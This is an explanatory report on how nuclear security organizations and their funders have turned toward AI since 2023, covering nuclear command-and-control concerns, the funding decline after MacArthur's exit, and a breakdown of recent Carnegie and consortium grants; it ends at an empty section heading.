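# How nuclear security organizations have turned toward artificial intelligence since 2023

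## What is the nuclear security field, and what is the AI–nuclear nexus?

The nuclear security field is the group of nongovernmental organizations, research institutes, university centres, scientists' movements and funders that work to reduce the dangers of nuclear weapons and nuclear materials. Its older subjects, which remain concerns, include the size of arsenals, the treaties that limit them, the spread of weapons to new countries and the risk of accidental war. New START, the treaty that reduced US and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), a brief for the US Congress. Since 2023 many organizations in the field have also taken up artificial intelligence (AI), some with a single report and others with permanent staff. How far the field has turned toward AI, and whether other nuclear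 work has suffered as a result, are disputed.

"Nuclear security" has two meanings. In the wide sense it covers everything above, and "the nuclear field" is short for the people who work on it. In the narrow sense it means protecting nuclear material and facilities from theft and sabotage. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, uses the narrow sense, as does *Nuclear Security and the Nuclear Supply Chain* (Lackner and Zarka, 2025). An organization's "nuclear security" budget may therefore pay for work on guards and fences, or on treaties and missiles.

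### The organizations

The Arms Control Association, which published *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), is a nonpartisan, membership-based advocacy group. It tries to build public understanding of and support for arms control, largely through its magazine, *Arms Control Today*. Think tanks write more for officials than for the public. One example is the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), founded in 1966, which collects open-source data on weapons and disarmament, analyzes it, and makes recommendations.

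University centres teach as well as publish. A well-known one is the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, at the Middlebury Institute in Monterey, California. In 2010 it and Austria's foreign ministry founded the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, which now trains diplomats.

Unofficial dialogue networks bring together people who can speak more freely than serving officials. The European Leadership Network, in London, convenes former ministers, officers and diplomats from across Europe. The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, a scientists' movement that began in 1957, also hold private talks. Pugwash's standing comes from researchers who understand the weapons, a few of whom helped build them.

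Foundations fund much of this work. Carnegie Corporation of New York, which recently became the Andrew Carnegie Foundation, makes grants for research and dialogue. (The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, is a separate organization.) Governments also provide funding. Germany's foreign ministry, for example, funded SIPRI's recent research on AI and nuclear weapons. Some large organizations fit several categories. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, publishes research, convenes experts and runs projects with governments.

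### From sensor to launch order

Much of the work on AI concerns nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that warn of attack, inform leaders and carry launch orders. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes NC3 as the people, equipment and systems that let the president make informed nuclear decisions that forces can execute. By some estimates, the American system consists of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space.

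A missile's engines give off infrared radiation, which satellites detect within minutes of launch. Radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and Britain then track the missile along its path. The warning system compares these two kinds of evidence before it reports an attack, because they depend on different physics and a fault in one is unlikely to appear in the other. The official term for this check is "dual phenomenology", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

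If the warning stands, the president joins an emergency conference with the secretary of defence, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other military leaders, who describe the attack and the options. The president can choose a prepared war plan from the briefcase that a military aide carries or, if time allows, ask for another. The Congressional Research Service explains that the president does not need anyone's agreement. The president confirms their identity with codes on a personal card, and the order goes to the Pentagon and US Strategic Command. Strategic Command then passes it to the crews of silos, bombers and submarines.

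A missile from Russian territory would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the US coast perhaps half that. Some analysts estimate that a president who wanted to fire before the warheads landed would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information and decide. US submarines at sea would probably survive an attack, so the president could also wait, and people have long argued about whether the United States should give up the option of launching on a warning alone. But the ten-minute case shaped the system, and it explains why faster processing of warning data attracts some people and frightens others.

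Designers of NC3 also face two competing demands. An authorized order must always get through, and no weapon may ever go off by accident or without presidential authority. Cortino and Murphy date the last significant upgrade of NC3 equipment to the 1980s, and the Congressional Budget Office expects the Pentagon to spend $154 billion on sustaining and modernizing it between 2025 and 2034. Replacement on that scale is a large part of why the use of AI in NC3 has become a practical question.

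Other countries' systems are harder to describe. In *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, Saalman (2026) notes that most of what outsiders know about China's system comes from secondary sources, which suggest that orders would go straight from the top military command to the launch units.

### Six kinds of question

The AI–nuclear nexus covers the ways AI and nuclear weapons, materials or policy affect each other. It includes the use of AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), to find hidden nuclear forces, and to aid verification. It also includes AI-aided cyberattacks, the spread of weapons knowledge, and nuclear history as a model for governing AI. These topics require quite different skills, and an organization that "works on AI" may work on only one of them.

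AI inside NC3 gets the most attention. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, sort its possible uses into warning, targeting and decision support, which means gathering and analysing information for commanders. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a 2025 article in the *Texas National Security Review*, describes a range of uses from autocomplete in a staff officer's word processor, to which nobody objects, to the decision to launch, which nobody has seriously proposed to hand to a computer. The hard cases lie between. The article's example is a false alarm in November 1979, when a training tape ended up in a live US warning computer. Someone had to look outside the data to see the mistake, because a good training tape contains exactly the data that a real attack would produce. An AI combining all the sensor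 data would almost certainly have judged the attack real.

A promise to keep a human "in the loop" is not a sufficient safeguard, because a leader whose only information is a machine's confident recommendation has little to judge it by. Some analysts are more hopeful. Saalman cites a 2018 report from Tsinghua University in Beijing, which argued that better reconnaissance could give distrustful governments more reliable information about each other. The subject also extends beyond launch authority. NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, from September 2026, describes AI as already entering the intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting that surround nuclear forces.

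Deterrence depends on forces that an enemy cannot find. A country that can still retaliate after a surprise attack has a second-strike capability, and missile submarines are the usual way to get one because they are hard to locate in the ocean. If an enemy could find them with AI and better sensors, a disarming first strike might look feasible. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined the technologies behind this worry and found that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens for a submarine's own noise, can improve detection. Sanchez found that progress there is gradual and judged a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. But Su and colleagues point out that a state that fears falling behind may diversify its arsenal or plan to launch on warning, and either could make a crisis more dangerous even if the fear is unfounded.

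AI can also help an attacker who works through computers and paperwork. Lackner and Zarka write that criminals or terrorists could use AI against a nuclear plant's supply chain by counterfeiting certificates or manipulating employees through more sophisticated social engineering. Such attacks fall under nuclear security in the narrow sense. In the weapons complex, the comparable worry is about nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Su and colleagues give the example of corrupted training data, which could skew a decision-support system's output without its users being able to see why.

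Groups that began with AI risk identify many of the same dangers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Convergence* lists four ways AI could raise nuclear danger: NC3, surveillance of nuclear forces, cyberattack and AI-generated disinformation. Only disinformation adds substantially to the think tanks' list, and it matters mostly because it could influence leaders in the few minutes they may have to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons.

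The spread of weapons knowledge is a separate problem because it concerns states and groups that do not yet have a bomb. The fear is that a capable AI model could give them expertise they would otherwise have to recruit. According to Saalman's summary, the US government's 2025 AI Action Plan includes nuclear and radiological weapons among the areas where AI may pose new national security risks. But a bomb also requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which a language model cannot provide.

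AI used for verification serves the field's traditional aims. Inspectors and analysts check that states keep arms control agreements, and the IAEA uses safeguards to check that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Both jobs involve a great deal of data. Saalman reports that an academic at Dalian Maritime University argued in 2022 that AI could make the review of arsenals more efficient and so strengthen the constraints that arms control agreements place on all parties. Work like this should still count as work on nuclear issues, even if a grant database files it under AI.

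Nuclear expertise can also be used to reduce the dangers of AI, with nuclear history as a model for governing it. NTI has brought experts together to discuss what eight decades of managing nuclear risk can teach about AI, and where the comparison fails. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues that it fails on verification. Satellites could detect a rival building submarines and missile silos, but AI development happens indoors and is mostly civilian. An inspector cannot tell what a computer is doing without seeing its code, which a determined cheat can disguise. The article concludes that nobody could verify an agreement to limit military AI. The objection has less force against limits on hardware, since large data centres are hard to hide, but it does suggest that the methods of nuclear arms control will not transfer to AI unchanged.

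### A scale of change, and the position before 2023

Almost every organization in the field has by now published something about AI, so the fact of publication is weak evidence of a turn. A scale of five steps separates the small changes from the large ones:

1. A one-off publication or event.
2. An earmarked project, with money tied to a named subject. The Vienna centre's January 2025 workshop on AI and the nuclear supply chain, for which the Canadian government paid, is an example.
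3. A standing programme with its own staff and no fixed end. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, has one on AI and NC3, whose work Cortino (2026), in *IST at STRATCOM*, describes.
4. A large share of the organization's budget and staff. Accounts and staff lists are the best evidence for this, since a programme can have a prominent web page and two employees.
5. A changed mission or name.

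Reorientation, meaning a lasting change in mission, budget, staff or programmes, begins at step 3. A step 2 project may grow into a programme or end when its grant does. An organization can reach a high step without changing its other nuclear work, by funding its AI programme with new money.

Nuclear forces were using AI well before 2023. Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, traces its use in NC3 back to the Cold War, when militaries used programs with hand-written rules to plan the logistics of launch orders and to guide missiles. Early warning was also partly automated, and Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes the existing systems as still semi-automated. Deep learning, in which a model learns patterns from data, is the new development. Such models can handle a far wider range of tasks, but it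 is much harder to trace how they reach an answer, and they can present wrong answers as certain.

Researchers in the nuclear field were writing about AI well before 2023. Saalman published an article on AI and China's nuclear posture in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in April 2018. SIPRI followed with a volume of essays in 2019 and a report in June 2020 that mapped AI and nuclear forces country by country, which Saalman calls an early effort of its kind. Jill Hruby began a paper on AI in nuclear-weapon systems during a 2018–2019 fellowship at NTI and wrote it with M. Nina Miller, a 2019 intern there. NTI released it in 2021, around the time Hruby left for a senior post at the US Department of Energy. *Arms Control Today* ran an article on AI and nuclear control in September 2022.

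Most of this work belongs on step 1. SIPRI's run of publications comes closer to step 2, and just one fellow and one intern wrote NTI's paper. Even so, these authors were ahead of most official planning. China's 2017 national AI plan mentioned nuclear matters only in a line about power plant security, and the Pentagon's 2018 AI strategy left out nuclear weapons.

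## What state was nuclear funding in before the turn to AI?

In 2021, the year NTI released Hruby and Miller's paper on AI, the John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation, the largest private funder of nuclear work, announced that it was leaving the field. It had made grants in international security since 1984, and several well-known institutions relied on its money as they grew. In the foundation's *Reflecting on the Origins and Successes of Our Nuclear Grantmaking*, Kennette Benedict, who once ran its security programme, remembers Stanford's security centre as "a tiny little program" when the grants began. MacArthur also provided some of the first funding for Harvard's Belfer Center. Other foundations had already left by 2021, and private money for nuclear work was probably falling, though it is hard to say by how much.

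### MacArthur's exit

In 2015 the MacArthur Foundation narrowed its giving to a few "Big Bets", each with a time limit, a large goal and a midpoint review. The nuclear bet was that governments could agree to stop making plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons, and to get rid of what they had. The foundation's *Nuclear Challenges* puts the cost of the bet at $100 million between 2015 and 2020, and the foundation's nuclear grants over three decades at $460 million. Carnegie Corporation of New York, the field's other main funder, counts about $180 million in nuclear grants since 1983.

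In the 2020 midpoint review, the MacArthur Foundation's outside evaluators, ORS Impact, thought well of the grantees, who had produced credible policy ideas and kept governments talking to each other. But the evaluators saw no "line-of-sight" to the programme's goals, which were a stronger set of nuclear treaties and institutions by 2025 and a negotiated agreement on weapons material by 2030. MacArthur announced in February 2021 that it would wind the programme down (MacArthur Foundation, *$21 Million to Support a Stronger More Diverse Nuclear Field*). Most outsiders seem to have learned of the decision from a *Politico* article that July.

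Grantees were baffled. In *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*, the Arms Control Association asked why a foundation that had missed one goal did not pick another within the same field. Michael Krepon argued in *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet* that success in preventing nuclear war mostly consists of things that do not happen, so a foundation that demands visible progress toward a fixed target will always find a reason to leave. Krepon acknowledged that he had made his career on such grants, but I think his point about measurement still holds. However, a funder who can see neither success nor failure also has no way to tell good work from bad.

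MacArthur's exit hurt small organizations badly. The Arms Control Association received $400,000 of its $1.6 million budget from MacArthur as core support, which it could spend as it chose. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, lost $335,000 a year, which its head, John Tierney, described as its largest grant. Alexandra Toma, who ran the Peace and Security Funders Group, an association of donors, mapped which funders supported which organizations in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (2022). She found a cluster of organizations with few major funders besides MacArthur, and predicted with "very high confidence" that the withdrawal would cause a massive brain drain.

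### How much money was there?

The most detailed yearly totals appear in the background notes to a Manifold forecasting question, *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*.

| Year | Private grants for nuclear issues |
|---|---|
| 2016 | $45.9 million |
| 2017 | $72.9 million |
| 2018 | $83.7 million |
| 2019 | $49.8 million |
| 2020 | $33.5 million |
| 2021 | $27.2 million |

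The question's writer planned to settle it using the Peace and Security Funding Map, a database that Toma's group runs with Candid, which collects data on foundations. The yearly figures evidently come from the same database. Taken at face value, they show funding falling by two thirds in three years.

MacArthur's exit cannot explain most of the decline. Its grants averaged about $15 million a year between 2014 and 2020, by Toma's count, while the total fell by $56 million, and nearly all of that fall came before 2021. Some of the decline may come from how grants are recorded. Foundations often approve three years of money at once, and a database that enters the whole sum in the year of approval will show a spike and then a slump, even if the grantees spend at a steady rate. Multi-year grants made exact annual budgets hard to calculate, according to an earlier survey of nuclear funders commissioned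 by the Hewlett Foundation.

The last years in the series may also be incomplete, since the question dates from 2022 and foundations report late. *Nuclear Weapons Are an Ever Present Danger*, a 2022 opinion piece in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, used the same database to report that less than 1 percent of peace and security funding in 2021 went to nuclear issues. Peace and security grants totaled roughly $435 million in 2019, according to an article that Carnegie Corporation of New York republished. One percent of that would be about $4 million, far less than $27.2 million. Either peace and security giving had grown more than sixfold in two years, or the figures were based on different totals for an unfinished year.

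I would therefore rely more on Toma's average of about $47 million a year than on any single year's figure, and I would be equally cautious about the 2018 peak and the 2021 low.

Other sources give other totals, mostly because they count different things. *Nuclear Weapons Policy*, a review from about 2015 by Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, cites $31 million a year for 2010 to 2012. That figure covers foundations but leaves out NTI, whose budget of $17 million to $18 million came mainly from other sources. Adding NTI would raise the total by more than half. The Funding Map includes grants from public charities as well as private foundations. Some of these charities, such as the Ploughshares Fund, raise money from foundations and then make their own grants, so the same dollar can be counted twice unless the duplicate is removed. None of these figures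 include government grants.

Even estimates of MacArthur's own contribution vary. Open Philanthropy put it at about $10 million for 2014. Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* gives about $20 million a year from 2015. That equals $100 million spread over five years, but over six years the average would be about $17 million.

The series stops at 2021, and only estimates exist for later years. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, a 2023 guide for donors, puts funding at about $30 million a year, but that figure is Toma's $47 million minus MacArthur's $15 million, rounded down, rather than a count of actual funding. Six forecasters answering Metaculus' *How much philanthropic funding will go to nuclear issues in 2025?* (2022) arrived at a median of $17.6 million, but they were very uncertain, with the middle half of the forecast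 range running from $7 million to $39 million.

In June 2022, Toma expected MacArthur's last grants to leave a gap of only about $5 million a year, because Longview Philanthropy, a newer grant-maker, planned to give around $10 million. Toma also recommended that donors learn the value of political giving from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX went bankrupt within months. One of the largest grants from its charitable arm had been partly for nuclear grant-making, and Founders Pledge judged that the collapse had significantly reduced the pool of possible nuclear funding. In 2025, a group of foundations including Longview and Founders Pledge formed a consortium to bring in new money.

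### What the last $30 million bought

The MacArthur Foundation's nuclear programme spent its final years on a "capstone" of roughly $30 million and ended in 2024. Nearly $26 million of the capstone money went to four purposes. The foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) graded progress on each as none, some, mixed or good.

| Purpose | Grants | Grantees | Progress |
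|---|---|---|---|
| Bring new people and organizations into the field | $5.5 million | 13 | Mixed |
| Challenge the prevailing theory of deterrence | $4.3 million | 5 | Some |
| Limit the security risks of nuclear power as a climate solution | $3.1 million | 5 | Some |
| Support "anchor" organizations | $12.8 million | 10 | Good |

The evaluators drew mainly on 62 interviews with 68 people between December 2022 and July 2024. About half of the interviews were with grantees, who had a strong incentive to call the money valuable, and the rest were with outside experts and other funders.

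The top grade went to the anchor organizations, but the stated goal was to offer them flexible support, which a foundation can do by giving money. The grade doesn't show that they could survive without MacArthur. Nearly half of the ten had found some replacement money. Most told the evaluators that they doubted they could carry on as before. A couple spoke of a crisis, a couple were confident, and the rest were anxious but hopeful.

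The evaluators also considered the field's large body of research and writing a strength and its lack of a shared identity a weakness. Most of the anchor organizations worked on arms control and disarmament, largely on their own, while small newer groups cared more about climate change or about who gets to work in the field. The same people had been in charge for decades, and newcomers struggled to establish themselves. Some grantees said that women and people of color who had recently joined were the first to leave, because money was scarce and working conditions were poor. These departures are at least a small part of the brain drain that Toma predicted, though the evidence is what a few grantees had noticed, not a count.

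### Earlier turns

The field had lost funding and attention before. The number of foundations making grants in international security fell from 75 in 1984 to 25 in 1994, according to figures that *Reclaiming Relevance* (Persbo and Seyle, 2025) takes from Mitchel Wallerstein, a former vice president of the MacArthur Foundation. The Cold War had ended, some funders thought arms control had stalled, and interest was moving to terrorism and civil wars.

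The next shock came in 2000, when the W. Alton Jones Foundation stopped being a major funder. Benedict (2004) estimates that it had supplied $10 million to $12 million of the roughly $40 million that peace and security organizations received each year. MacArthur supplied about the same share two decades later.

The attacks of September 11, 2001, changed priorities so much that Wallerstein had to rework large parts of an article he had already written, *Whither the role of private foundations in support of international security policy?* Philanthropy Roundtable's *Arms and the Foundation* mentions, with little enthusiasm, that MacArthur set aside $5 million for long-term responses to terrorism. NTI also started in 2001, with about $50 million a year, more than the whole field had been getting.

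Little of that money reached the groups that had lost their funder. Benedict explains that NTI often spent it directly on removing dangerous material. For example, it helped take highly enriched uranium out of research laboratories in the former Yugoslavia. Organizations that lobbied for treaties or studied arsenals received fewer grants than they had hoped. By 2003, NTI's commitment had halved.

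Work on securing nuclear materials continued after the first surge of funding. NTI's president told Open Philanthropy that the group's removal of material from Serbia led to a US government programme that spent billions of dollars on similar projects. The Hewlett Foundation took up the security of nuclear materials in 2008 and wound down its nuclear work in 2014. MacArthur's grants that year still centred on keeping such material from terrorists, and the Big Bet that followed was about the same plutonium and uranium. By 2023 Founders Pledge was advising donors to fund other work. It reasoned that if a terrorist bomb killed 100,000 people and an all-out war killed a billion, preventing the war would be 10,000 times as valuable, other things being equal. They may not be equal, since nobody knows how likely each event is, but the advice shows how far this agenda had lost favour with some newer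 funders.

The turn to climate was much smaller, and it began with a funder rather than an event. MacArthur expected nuclear power to grow as countries cut carbon emissions, and it wanted people to plan for the spread of reactors and fuel. Its grantees included the Good Energy Collective, the Council on Strategic Risks and Third Way, a centre-left think tank. The grantees came to understand the different sides better and got some of them talking. But supporters of nuclear energy thought its benefits outweighed the risk that more countries would get nuclear weapons, security specialists worried about new reactor designs, and neither side much trusted the other.

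The grants were also meant to persuade climate donors to fund the security side, but they had little success. Many environmental funders still opposed nuclear power altogether, and the evaluators wrote that philanthropic support for the agenda "remains limited" as MacArthur left. A government was by then paying for material security, but the climate work had no obvious funder to replace MacArthur. There is no public account, however, of what each grantee did next.

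These earlier changes also affected the kind of funding available. By 2004, Benedict had noticed that foundations were moving from core support to one- to three-year grants for particular projects. Organizations then spent more time writing proposals, and Benedict feared that they would be "hollowed out". A group that depends on project grants also has to follow its donors' interests more closely than one with core support. MacArthur had been a partial exception, so its departure mattered more than its share of total funding suggests.

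In 2022, Carnegie Corporation and Open Philanthropy were paying for much of the work on emerging technologies. Toma expected that year that, with less money available, the remaining funders would have to choose between continuing to support this work and protecting the experts who worked on existing threats. Toma did not predict which they would choose. The first question Toma listed for new funders was how military AI would affect nuclear command and control.

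## How much of the new nuclear grant money goes to AI?

The remaining funders have funded both work on emerging technologies and experts on existing threats, and a small part of the money has gone to AI alone. Between October 2025 and January 2026, Carnegie Corporation and the consortium of foundations it hosts announced 31 nuclear grants totaling $13.9 million. Two grants totaling $900,000, about 6 percent of the money, are specifically for work on AI and nuclear weapons. About 20 percent went to projects that use AI as a tool or study several new technologies at once. The other 73 percent went to projects with no stated connection to AI.

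### What the funders asked for

In January 2025, Carnegie Corporation of New York invited proposals on how new technologies affect nuclear risks. It was most interested in outer space, AI, cyberspace and quantum technology (*$3.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded by Carnegie Corporation*, 2025). Applicants could study how these technologies affect deterrence, the likelihood of nuclear crises and the chances of future arms control agreements. Seven organizations won between $300,000 and $500,000 each.

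The Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers followed in April 2025. Carnegie Corporation, Longview Philanthropy, Founders Pledge, the foundation PAX sapiens and an anonymous donor pledged $10.2 million over two years. Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* described the aim as building nuclear expertise, particularly on reducing risk and on nuclear weapons' links with space and AI.

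The consortium is more like a shared application process than a common fund. Carnegie Corporation coordinates it, but each member reviews the applications itself and controls its own grants, according to Open Nuclear Network's *PAX sapiens joins new philanthropic consortium to reduce nuclear risks*. A project can therefore have one backer or several, and no single member can commit the others' money to AI or stop them from spending on it.

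The members' first call, in June 2025, had five headings. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Call for Proposals* (2025) listed emerging technologies first, with AI, space, cyber and quantum as examples. The others were arms control and nonproliferation, open-source information and risk modelling, training for newcomers, and crisis management. Proposals needed to fit only one heading, so they did not have to involve AI.

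The consortium's members received nearly 500 applications. In January 2026 they chose 12 projects, worth $5.44 million, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026). Longview puts the value of the promising proposals at more than $68 million, so the members could fund about 8 percent of that amount. The shortfall of over $60 million is more than the whole field received from private funders in an average year before 2021, by Toma's count. Money was clearly a tighter limit than ideas, although applicants tend to ask for what a call allows and many would have applied elsewhere too.

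In April 2026 the consortium issued a second call for proposals with three headings: escalation and crises, verification and monitoring, and governance and expertise. Emerging technologies no longer had their own heading. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Second Call for Proposals* (2026) lists AI, along with space and cyber, among the areas that might become entangled with a nuclear crisis. The members offered small grants of $50,000 to $200,000 and large ones of up to $1 million, and expected to announce decisions in late fall or winter 2026. No awards had appeared by early December.

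AI thus became less prominent over the three calls. A project on AI in nuclear command and control would still fit easily into the 2026 call, which lists command and control vulnerabilities as a topic. But if the funders had wanted to push the whole field toward AI, they would probably have made AI more prominent with each call.

The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish funder, has also joined the consortium and will contribute from the second round on. According to its *GCF joins Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026), the foundation counts military uses of AI among the dangers it wants to manage, but it joined because of the catastrophic risks of nuclear weapons.

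### Sorting the 31 grants

The announcements overlap because Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded by Carnegie Corporation* (2026) covers both 12 grants that the foundation made alone and its contributions to eight of the consortium's projects. Adding up the totals in the press releases gives almost $17 million but counts nearly $3 million twice. The table below leaves out the eight repeated entries and uses the full consortium award for each project.

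| Round | AI is the subject | AI is a tool, or one technology among several | No stated link to AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Corporation, October 2025 | 1 grant, $0.50 million | 4 grants, $2.00 million | 2 grants, $0.71 million | 7 grants, $3.21 million |
| Carnegie Corporation, January 2026 | 1 grant, $0.40 million | None | 11 grants, $4.85 million | 12 grants, $5.25 million |
| Consortium, January 2026 | None | 2 grants, $0.84 million | 10 grants, $4.60 million | 12 grants, $5.44 million |
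| All | 2 grants, $0.90 million | 6 grants, $2.84 million | 23 grants, $10.16 million | 31 grants, $13.89 million |

Carnegie Corporation made both of the AI grants. It gave the Arms Control Association $500,000 to work with the European Leadership Network and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment on safety recommendations for AI in nuclear operations. It gave the Institute for Security and Technology $400,000 for a programme that links AI and nuclear policy. Both grants run for two years, so together they provide about $450,000 a year, shared among at least four organizations, or enough to pay for a handful of specialists.

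The six grants in the middle column are harder to classify:

| Grantee | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Federation of American Scientists, with the British American Security Information Council | $500,000 | How new technologies threaten mobile missile launchers and submarines |
| Princeton University | $500,000 | What key new technologies can do, and what that means for nuclear stability |
| RAND Corporation, with the Atlantic Council | $500,000 | Whether new technologies can strengthen deterrence without a large nuclear build-up |
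| Rhode Island School of Design | $500,000 | How new technologies affect decisions and escalation in a nuclear crisis |
| Perry World House, University of Pennsylvania | $385,000 | Confidence-building between the United States and China, including on emerging technologies |
| Search for Common Ground, with CulturePulse | $450,000 | A simulation platform that uses AI to model escalation and test ways out of it |

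Only the Search for Common Ground description mentions AI by name, and it presents AI as a method rather than a danger. The other five refer to "emerging technologies" and are included in this column because the funders use that term to cover AI, among other things. It is unclear from the short descriptions how much of the work will concern AI.

A strict count, which includes only the three projects that name AI, gives about 10 percent of the money. A looser count assumes that the five projects on several technologies each spend a quarter of their grant on AI, since Carnegie Corporation named four technologies in its call. Research on AI as a subject would then get about $1.5 million, or 11 percent. The quarter is a guess, and the true share surely varies by project. The project on submarines and mobile launchers may well spend more, given what Sanchez found about AI and sonar. Both counts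 come to around a tenth, so 6 percent is probably a little low as an estimate of the AI work these grants pay for, and 27 percent, which adds the first two columns, is much too high.

Space received more than twice as much money as AI alone. Five grants, worth $2.07 million or about 15 percent of the total, deal with nuclear dangers in orbit and conflict in space. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology received $600,000 to study whether inspectors could tell if a satellite was carrying a nuclear warhead, which the Outer Space Treaty forbids. The Council on Strategic Risks will hold talks on strengthening the same treaty. The University of Texas at Austin and NTI will model the economic damage from a nuclear explosion in space. The Foreign Policy Research Institute received two grants, one to work with commercial space companies on preventing conflict and the other to model nuclear escalation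 in orbit.

Together, the projects on AI, space and emerging technologies in general have about 39 percent of the money. That figure excludes Search for Common Ground, which uses technology to study an older problem. The share is large enough to take Toma's worry about experts on existing threats seriously. But AI accounts for only part of it, and one of the calls accepted only projects on these subjects. In the consortium's first round, where applicants could choose freely among five headings, the share was about 32 percent, and most of that was for space.

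The other 18 grants account for 58 percent of the money and cover subjects that would have been familiar to people in the field 20 years ago. The National Academy of Sciences will hold unofficial talks with Russian experts. The Verification Research, Training and Information Centre, in London, will use open sources to estimate how much weapons material China has. The University of Wisconsin–Madison is building a model of the effects of nuclear war, and the Outrider Foundation will train journalists. A title can make a project seem more or less related to AI than it is. New America's "Ctrl-Alt-Deter" is about stopping a war after someone has used a nuclear weapon, though the title sounds like a computing project.

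The awards don't show how many applicants wanted to work on AI. They would look the same if a third of the 500 applications were about AI and the consortium's members turned nearly all of those down, or if only a few were about AI because researchers preferred other subjects.

### AI work that a count can miss

Some recipients can move money to AI without outsiders noticing. Carnegie Corporation of New York (2025) describes four of its 12 January awards as core or general support in the list of grants its board approved in December. Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security received $800,000, Harvard's Managing the Atom project $600,000, and the Carnegie Endowment's nuclear programme and U.S. Pugwash $500,000 each. These total $2.4 million, almost three times the value of the two AI grants. AI would get at most 44 percent of the money, and only if these four recipients and the six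 projects in the middle column spent all their grants on AI, which nobody expects.

Grants with unrelated titles may also fund AI work. In September 2025 the foundation renewed its support for a series of opinion pieces in *The New York Times* "on the threats posed by nuclear weapons". The title doesn't mention AI, but the full description in Carnegie Corporation of New York's *The New York Times Company* lists the link between AI and nuclear weapons first among several topics, which include undersea navigation and the International Atomic Energy Agency. The foundation does not give the amount, and the grant is not among the 31.

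Several other nuclear grants that the foundation made outside its calls are not for AI either. In June 2025, it approved $850,000 in general support for the Arms Control Association (Carnegie Corporation of New York, 2025). That September, its board approved $1 million in core support for NTI's nuclear programme, $825,000 for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, $750,000 for an educational game about nuclear security and $500,000 for the Risk and Security Laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley (Carnegie Corporation of New York, 2025). In June 2026, it approved $600,000 for a video series on nuclear risk by Complexly, a media company (Andrew Carnegie Foundation, 2026).

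These six grants add $4.5 million, and none of their descriptions mentions AI. Including them lowers the share of money for AI alone from about 6 percent to just under 5. It also makes the exact share harder to know, because $3.2 million of the added money is core or general support, which could pay for AI work, and at least one recipient, NTI, already works on AI.

The Arms Control Association has won both a grant for AI work and a larger one with no subject attached, which gives some reason to doubt that funders now offer money only to groups willing to work on AI. The larger grant, from Carnegie Corporation, provides $425,000 a year for two years, slightly more than the core support the association lost when MacArthur left. The association shares the AI grant with two partners. The general grant may continue older support from Carnegie Corporation, so it does not prove that the association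 has made up its loss.

The consortium is less generous in this respect. All 12 of its first awards were for projects, and the rules for its second round allow no more than 15 percent for indirect costs, such as rent and administration. A think tank that relied on grants like these would have little to spend between projects on experts in any subject, including AI.

Searching Carnegie Corporation's grant lists for the term "AI" leads to the opposite error, because it also finds grants that don't concern nuclear weapons. These include $900,000 to build AI skills in African universities, $1 million for an AI-driven library of translated Chinese sources and $1.2 million for a project on using AI to find safe routes for refugees. Together, these three grants are worth more than three times as much as the two on AI and nuclear weapons. Their stated purpose is to use or teach AI, not to make it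 safer.

### What else competes for Carnegie Corporation's money?

AI may not be the main competitor for nuclear grant money at Carnegie Corporation of New York, the field's largest private funder. In October 2025 the foundation reorganized its international grants around conflict, the movement of people, and non-state actors such as companies and armed groups. Nuclear weapons fall under conflict, where the foundation promised special attention to "regional flashpoints, new technologies, and strategic threats" (Carnegie Corporation of New York, 2025).

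The other two subjects, migration and non-state actors, soon received their own round of grants. *More than $19 Million in Grants from the Andrew Carnegie Foundation* (Crooks, 2026) describes 12 grants of between $1 million and $2 million each. They total $19.4 million, more than the 31 nuclear grants combined, and the smallest is larger than any of the 31.

The foundation's board approved few nuclear grants in the first half of 2026. Carnegie Corporation of New York (2026) lists two grants on North Korea in March, each of $600,000, and the Complexly series was the only clearly nuclear grant in June. Neither list includes a grant on AI and nuclear weapons. Half a year is too short to show a trend, particularly since the foundation had just announced a large nuclear round in January and may announce another. But migration may be at least as likely as AI to displace nuclear grants at this foundation.

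### Ploughshares

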